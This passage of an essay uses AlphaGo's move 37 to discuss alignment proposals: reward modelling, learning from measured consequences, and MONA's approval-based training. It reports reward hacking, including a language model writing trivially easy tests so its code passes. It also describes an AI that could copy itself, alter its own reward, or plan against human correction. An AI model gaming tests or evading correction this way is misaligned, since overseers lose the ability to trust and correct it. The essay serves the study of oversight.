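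Leike and colleagues also use move 37 as their example of a creative solution that people should want from AI. They write that no human would have recommended it, and that it "completely turned the game in AlphaGo's favor". The first claim is nearly true, but no account from the time supports the second. Redmond placed the turning point later, and Lee said he had never felt ahead.

More importantly, they argue that a reward model must distinguish such moves from loopholes, meaning behavior that earns a high reward without doing what the user wanted, even though both look strange. In Go, nobody had to make this distinction for move 37, because the rules determine the winner and so no legal move can be a loophole. A reward model is based only on the user's ratings.

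Leike and colleagues raise the best objection themselves. In an experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new program against it. The program's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Continued ratings from the user can correct such errors, but only if the user notices them. Leike and colleagues say this reliance on the user may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

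Leike and colleagues suggest using AI systems trained on simpler tasks to help people rate work they cannot judge alone. For example, if a system writes a novel, helper systems could summarise the plot and check the prose. Go professionals already work somewhat like this when they use an engine to judge a move. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one helper's mistakes would grow as it helped to train the next.

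### Waiting for consequences or approving in advance

Two more recent proposals draw opposite conclusions from the experts' reactions to surprising moves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training AI on what they call human prejudgement, meaning an expert's rating of an action made without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from measured consequences. For a cake recipe, that would mean asking people who have eaten the cake rather than having an expert rate the recipe.

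The Go examples support the first part of their argument well. If professionals had rated AlphaGo's moves in advance and it had learned only from those ratings, it would probably have learned to avoid move 37 and the early corner invasion. But ratings can change. Fan Hui says he changed his mind about move 37 in about ten seconds, and professionals with their own engines soon rated the invasion differently.

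Silver and Sutton also write that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. The evidence for this is good for Go openings and weaker for chess, though much of the change in Go began with AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton concede that the methods behind these programs did not carry over from games to open-ended problems, but they expect this to change as AI systems act in the world and learn from many kinds of measurement, such as exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels.

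Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the best objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Measurements can differ from what people want. A system rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton answer such examples by proposing that users' reactions adjust the reward over time, so that people can correct a bad goal before it does much damage. Byrnes replies that some actions leave no time for correction, such as a system copying itself to another computer or changing its own reward. He adds that a system good at planning would expect people to interfere and would prepare for it.

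Nobody can test this last argument with a Go program, whose only actions are moves on a board. Byrnes is more certain of the outcome than the evidence allows, but correctly identifies a difference from Go, where a developer can always correct a program after it loses. Silver and Sutton accept part of the concern, writing that systems pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene and that systems that do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

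Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the other side. They worry about plans in which several steps together earn a high reward for something nobody wanted. In ordinary training, a system chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

Their method replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be without seeing what it leads to. Training therefore gives the system no incentive to prepare a plan whose purpose the overseer cannot see.

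In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

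Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with the method, because the overseer would not have seen the point of the move. They argue that people can admire the move only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. If the reward were faulty, an incomprehensible strategy could be brilliant, or it could be earning a high reward by mistake.

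The rules of Go provide a perfect reward, but that does not make every strange move good. KataGo also trained on those rules and still misjudged rings of its own stones. The rules ensure that the final score counts such a mistake correctly if an opponent exploits it, but not that the engine will avoid it.

The best objection to MONA is that it loses good ideas. Even an excellent move may add only two or three percentage points to the chance of winning, so giving up one surprising move matters little, but giving up all of them could remove much of an engine's advantage over people. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the method could still produce superhuman performance, because people can recognise many good plans that they could not have made. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered fairly easy to detect and repair. MONA also offers no protection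 when a single action is harmful.

The overseer could recover some of the lost moves by consulting a stronger predictor, an option Farquhar and colleagues discuss. KataGo chose the same point as AlphaGo's move 37, so a professional with KataGo might have approved the move in advance, but would have had to trust KataGo. No public engine was strong enough to help in March 2016.

### Conditions that board games meet

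Silver and Sutton's proposal works best when people can let the consequences happen and measure them correctly. Board games make both easy because they meet four conditions:

- The rules are fixed. Chess and Go have occasionally changed theirs, as FIDE did with the fifty-move rule, but not during a game. A doctor or a company may face new laws or a new disease halfway through a plan.
- Everyone agrees who won. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is less simple even in the computer game StarCraft, where people may expect a program to limit how many actions it takes per minute. In a conversation, people may disagree about what a good result would be.
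- Programs can repeat a game quickly and cheaply. A computer can play the 19,600 games needed to test one small improvement, whereas a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton regard this slowness as a possible safety benefit, because it would limit how fast AI systems could improve.
- Failure is harmless. Leike and colleagues note that researchers can simply restart a simulation, but a robot can injure someone and an assistant can send an email that nobody can take back.

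Even in Go, human experts lacked some of these advantages. Lee played five games against AlphaGo, and most professionals had seen only Fan's five formal games before they made their forecasts. Only the programs could easily play game after game. People benefited later, when they could consult engines that had learned from those games.

In mathematics, by comparison, a formal proving system checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, so mathematicians can know that a result is true before they understand the proof. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with such a system. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

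Formal proof checking is closer to an endgame database than to an engine's estimate, because the verdict is exact. Small samples are not a problem either, because one correct proof settles a question and failed attempts do no harm. Unlike a database, a proof also contains reasons, though people may need a long time to turn thousands of formal steps into ideas they can use. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, which may make its proofs harder to understand.
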